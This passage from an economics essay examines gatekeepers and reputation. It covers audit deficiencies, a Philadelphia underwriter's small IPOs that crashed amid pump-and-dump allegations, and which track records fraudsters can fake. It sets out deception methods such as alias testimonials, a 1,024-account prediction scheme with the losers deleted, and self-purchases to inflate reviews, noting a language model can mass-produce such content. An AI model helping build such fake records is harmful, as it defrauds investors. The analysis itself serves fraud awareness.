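Coffee also suggests that the four biggest accounting firms face so little competition that they don't need to protect their reputations, and that investors now care less about audited accounts. A few firms may have lost their reputations in earlier scandals and survive by deferring to managers. He doesn't commit to any of these explanations. A simpler underlying problem is that managers may prefer an undemanding audit, in which case auditors compete on price rather than on how much they find.

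Audit regulators reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017. That is a poor rate for a business that depends on trust, although a deficiency isn't a missed fraud and regulators may pick the riskier audits to inspect. Coffee proposes that regulators publicly grade auditors on a curve and that shareholders with 10% of a company be able to propose a replacement auditor. Grades would make it easier for investors to learn when an auditor's approval gives little assurance. The right to propose a replacement would help less at a company like Alder, whose small shareholders have little reason to organise a vote.

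The volunteers who rated ICOs had even less to lose. Investors paid them nothing for accuracy, so m was close to zero and almost any bribe exceeded m/r. The formula predicts both the reciprocal dealings that Barth and colleagues found and the sale of ratings that the press reported. An expert who sells ratings needs investors to keep believing them, but that matters little in a boom that everyone expects to end.

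### Eleven offerings and one underwriter

Bancroft Capital, a firm near Philadelphia, is known for hiring military veterans and selling bonds for large organisations such as JPMorgan Chase and Fannie Mae. Between the spring of 2024 and September 2025 it also filed to be lead underwriter for at least 14 small IPOs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Social media ‘pump and dump’ fraudsters targeted tiny Nasdaq stocks* reports that 11 of them went ahead and raised $100 million in total. At the standard 7% rate, underwriting fees would come to about $7 million.

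Ten of the 11 stocks shot up, four of them from $4 to more than $100 within a month, and all 11 then crashed. On May 1, 2026, nine traded between 54% and 98% below their IPO prices, and Nasdaq had removed the other two. TEN Holdings, a digital events company in Pennsylvania, sold shares at $6 in February 2025. They reached just over $100 on February 13 and fell to about $31 the next day.

Those prices are documented, but who caused them has not been established. When the newspaper reported this in May 2026, no regulator had accused Bancroft or its founder of wrongdoing over the IPOs. On his lawyer's advice, the founder declined to comment. TEN's media adviser blames unknown manipulators and points out that company officials couldn't sell their shares for six months.

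The accusations against Bancroft come from investors' lawsuits. In April 2026, a shareholder of Fitness Champs, a Singapore swimming school, sued the company, its auditor and Bancroft, alleging that they had not warned buyers that manipulators might target the stock. Bancroft's lawyer replied that the suit did not connect anything the firm had done to a pump-and-dump, and that small IPOs often lose money. The investor then dropped Bancroft from the case before any court had ruled on the claim, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bancroft Capital has been dropped from a post-IPO ‘pump and dump’ lawsuit* (2026).

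Bancroft was also sole underwriter of the $8.8 million IPO of Magnitude International, as its law firm, Taft, announced. The plaintiffs in the class action over that company, which Romero describes, allege that Bancroft had played the same role in at least 11 other foreign offerings that ended badly. (The Inquirer counted 11 in all, one of them American.) They make a similar allegation about the auditor, WWC, and say that the American audit regulator censured it in 2022 for failing to supervise an overseas affiliate. They argue that the offering documents should have disclosed these histories. If courts agreed, prospectuses would have to include the gatekeepers' track records, which issuers couldn't invent.

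Jay Ritter, a finance professor who collects IPO data, told the Inquirer that almost all offerings of this kind crash. Bancroft's record may therefore reflect the type of deal more than anything the firm did. The record was useful to buyers either way. An investor who was offered Fitness Champs shares in September 2025 could have looked up the underwriter's earlier offerings and found TEN's price chart from seven months before.

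Few buyers looked, which explains how an underwriter could keep getting such business without doing anything dishonest. Issuers choose the underwriter, and they have their money before the price collapses. Later buyers take the losses, but they have often never heard of the underwriter and can't take future business away from it. Bancroft stopped doing small IPOs after Nasdaq changed its rules, not after the first crashes. A flat 7% fee also fails one of Megginson and Weiss's conditions, because a company that investors know nothing about pays the same rate as one they understand well.

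In November 2022, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA published alerts about small IPOs that, JD Supra notes, stressed underwriters' duties as gatekeepers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-25* described unusual price rises on or shortly after the first day of trading. In October 2025, FINRA began reviewing firms that had worked on several small foreign offerings, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Announces Probe of Broker-Dealers' Small-Cap Foreign Activity*. In March 2026, a House committee wrote to three other underwriters, D. Boral Capital, Dominari Securities and Revere Securities, claiming that they had enabled manipulation either knowingly or through weak controls. *IPO Underwriters' Role in Chinese Stock Fraud Probed by House* (Miller, 2026) reports that the firms didn't immediately respond.

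Investors increasingly sue underwriters and auditors too. The D&O Diary's *Pump and Dump Securities Suit Adds to Growing Market Manipulation Litigation Trend* (2026) describes a suit over Megan Holdings, a Malaysian builder of fish farms, that names the company's underwriter and former auditor. InvestmentNews' *Lawsuit accuses underwriters of enabling pump-and-dump using stolen advisor identities* (2026) reports that the Picard Medical suit names four underwriters and an auditor, and that one of those underwriters, R.F. Lafferty, is also a defendant in the Concorde case. These claims are unproven, and a firm that handles many tiny listings will appear in many lawsuits whether or not it did anything wrong.

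### Records that software can fake

After AI made proposals less informative, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on applicants' past work and reviews. Investors may do the same, so it matters which records a fraudster can invent.

| Record | What a fake requires | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonials, reviews and followers that nobody verifies | Accounts and free text | Very little |
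| Screenshots of past profits | An image editor | Asking the broker directly |
| A public history of predictions | Many accounts, with the losing ones deleted | Seeing every account the person ran |
| Reviews tied to completed payments | Purchases from oneself, plus the site's fee | The site checking who the buyers are |
| Years of audited accounts or past offerings | Years of work, or an old company to buy | Calling the auditor, checking when the owners changed |

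The Fitness Champs suit alleges that promoters filled WhatsApp with testimonials under aliases and false photographs. A "Professor Davis" invited people to a "Diamond Investment Club" and promised gains of 40% to 90%. People may have written all of this by hand, but software makes it easy to invent a hundred students who praise the professor and answer questions at any hour.

A fraudster can build a convincing record of correct predictions without faking any entry, even on a public site that dates each one. Suppose the fraudster opens 1,024 accounts and has each publish a different sequence of ten "up" or "down" calls on a stock. Exactly one account will be right all ten times. The fraudster deletes the rest and shows investors that one. Writing plausible commentary for 1,024 accounts used to take a large staff, but a language model can now do it in an afternoon.

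Tying reviews to payments gives limited protection, because Birch can buy from itself, just as a token team can to inflate its revenue. Buying 500 of its own $20 products through a site that charges 10% would cost it only $1,000 in fees. The site has to verify that the buyers are independent of Birch, for example from their bank accounts, as well as that they paid.

A genuine record may not deter fraud if the seller can gain more by cheating than the record is worth. A freelancer with 500 genuine five-star jobs might earn an extra $5,000 a year because of them, which makes the reputation worth $50,000 at a 10% discount rate. That is a good reason to trust the freelancer with a $100 job, but it doesn't protect investors who hand over $10 million.

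### What newcomers pay

If investors stop trusting documents and trust only long records, established companies gain and Alder loses. Shapiro's model gives a rough idea of how much. If customers need one year to learn what they bought, a newcomer loses $60 per unit before it earns a premium. If they need five years, it has to sell at the lowest price for all five, and the present value of its total loss is about $250. Fake records could also prolong the losses, because people would take longer to believe a genuine record.

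Venture capital backing, which lends a company the investor's reputation, is also expensive. Megginson and Weiss cite research showing that venture capitalists fund less than 1% of the proposals they receive and expect to earn between 25% and more than 50% a year. At those rates, a $1 million investment has to grow to between $3 million and $7.6 million in five years. Many honest companies would refuse these terms or never be offered them.

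In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum standard makes entry cheaper for sellers who can meet it. If the worst legal product cost $70 to make instead of $40, the newcomer would lose only $30, and the premium would halve because cheating would save less. A regulator could raise the minimum in this way, at little cost to Alder, by confirming that every issuer's auditor exists. Nasdaq's $15 million float requirement is also a minimum standard, but Alder can't meet it.

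Alder could also gain trust through a business partner. Choi and Peitz discuss research on how established retailers vouch for unknown manufacturers, and model suppliers who care which newcomers they sell to because their own reputations depend on it. One of Alder's eleven water utilities could similarly vouch for Alder by publishing its own test results. A town's only water company wouldn't lose many customers if its results turned out to be wrong, so its reputation is a weak guarantee. But it gains nothing by lying about a sensor unless somebody bribes it, whereas an underwriter earns its fee only if the shares sell.
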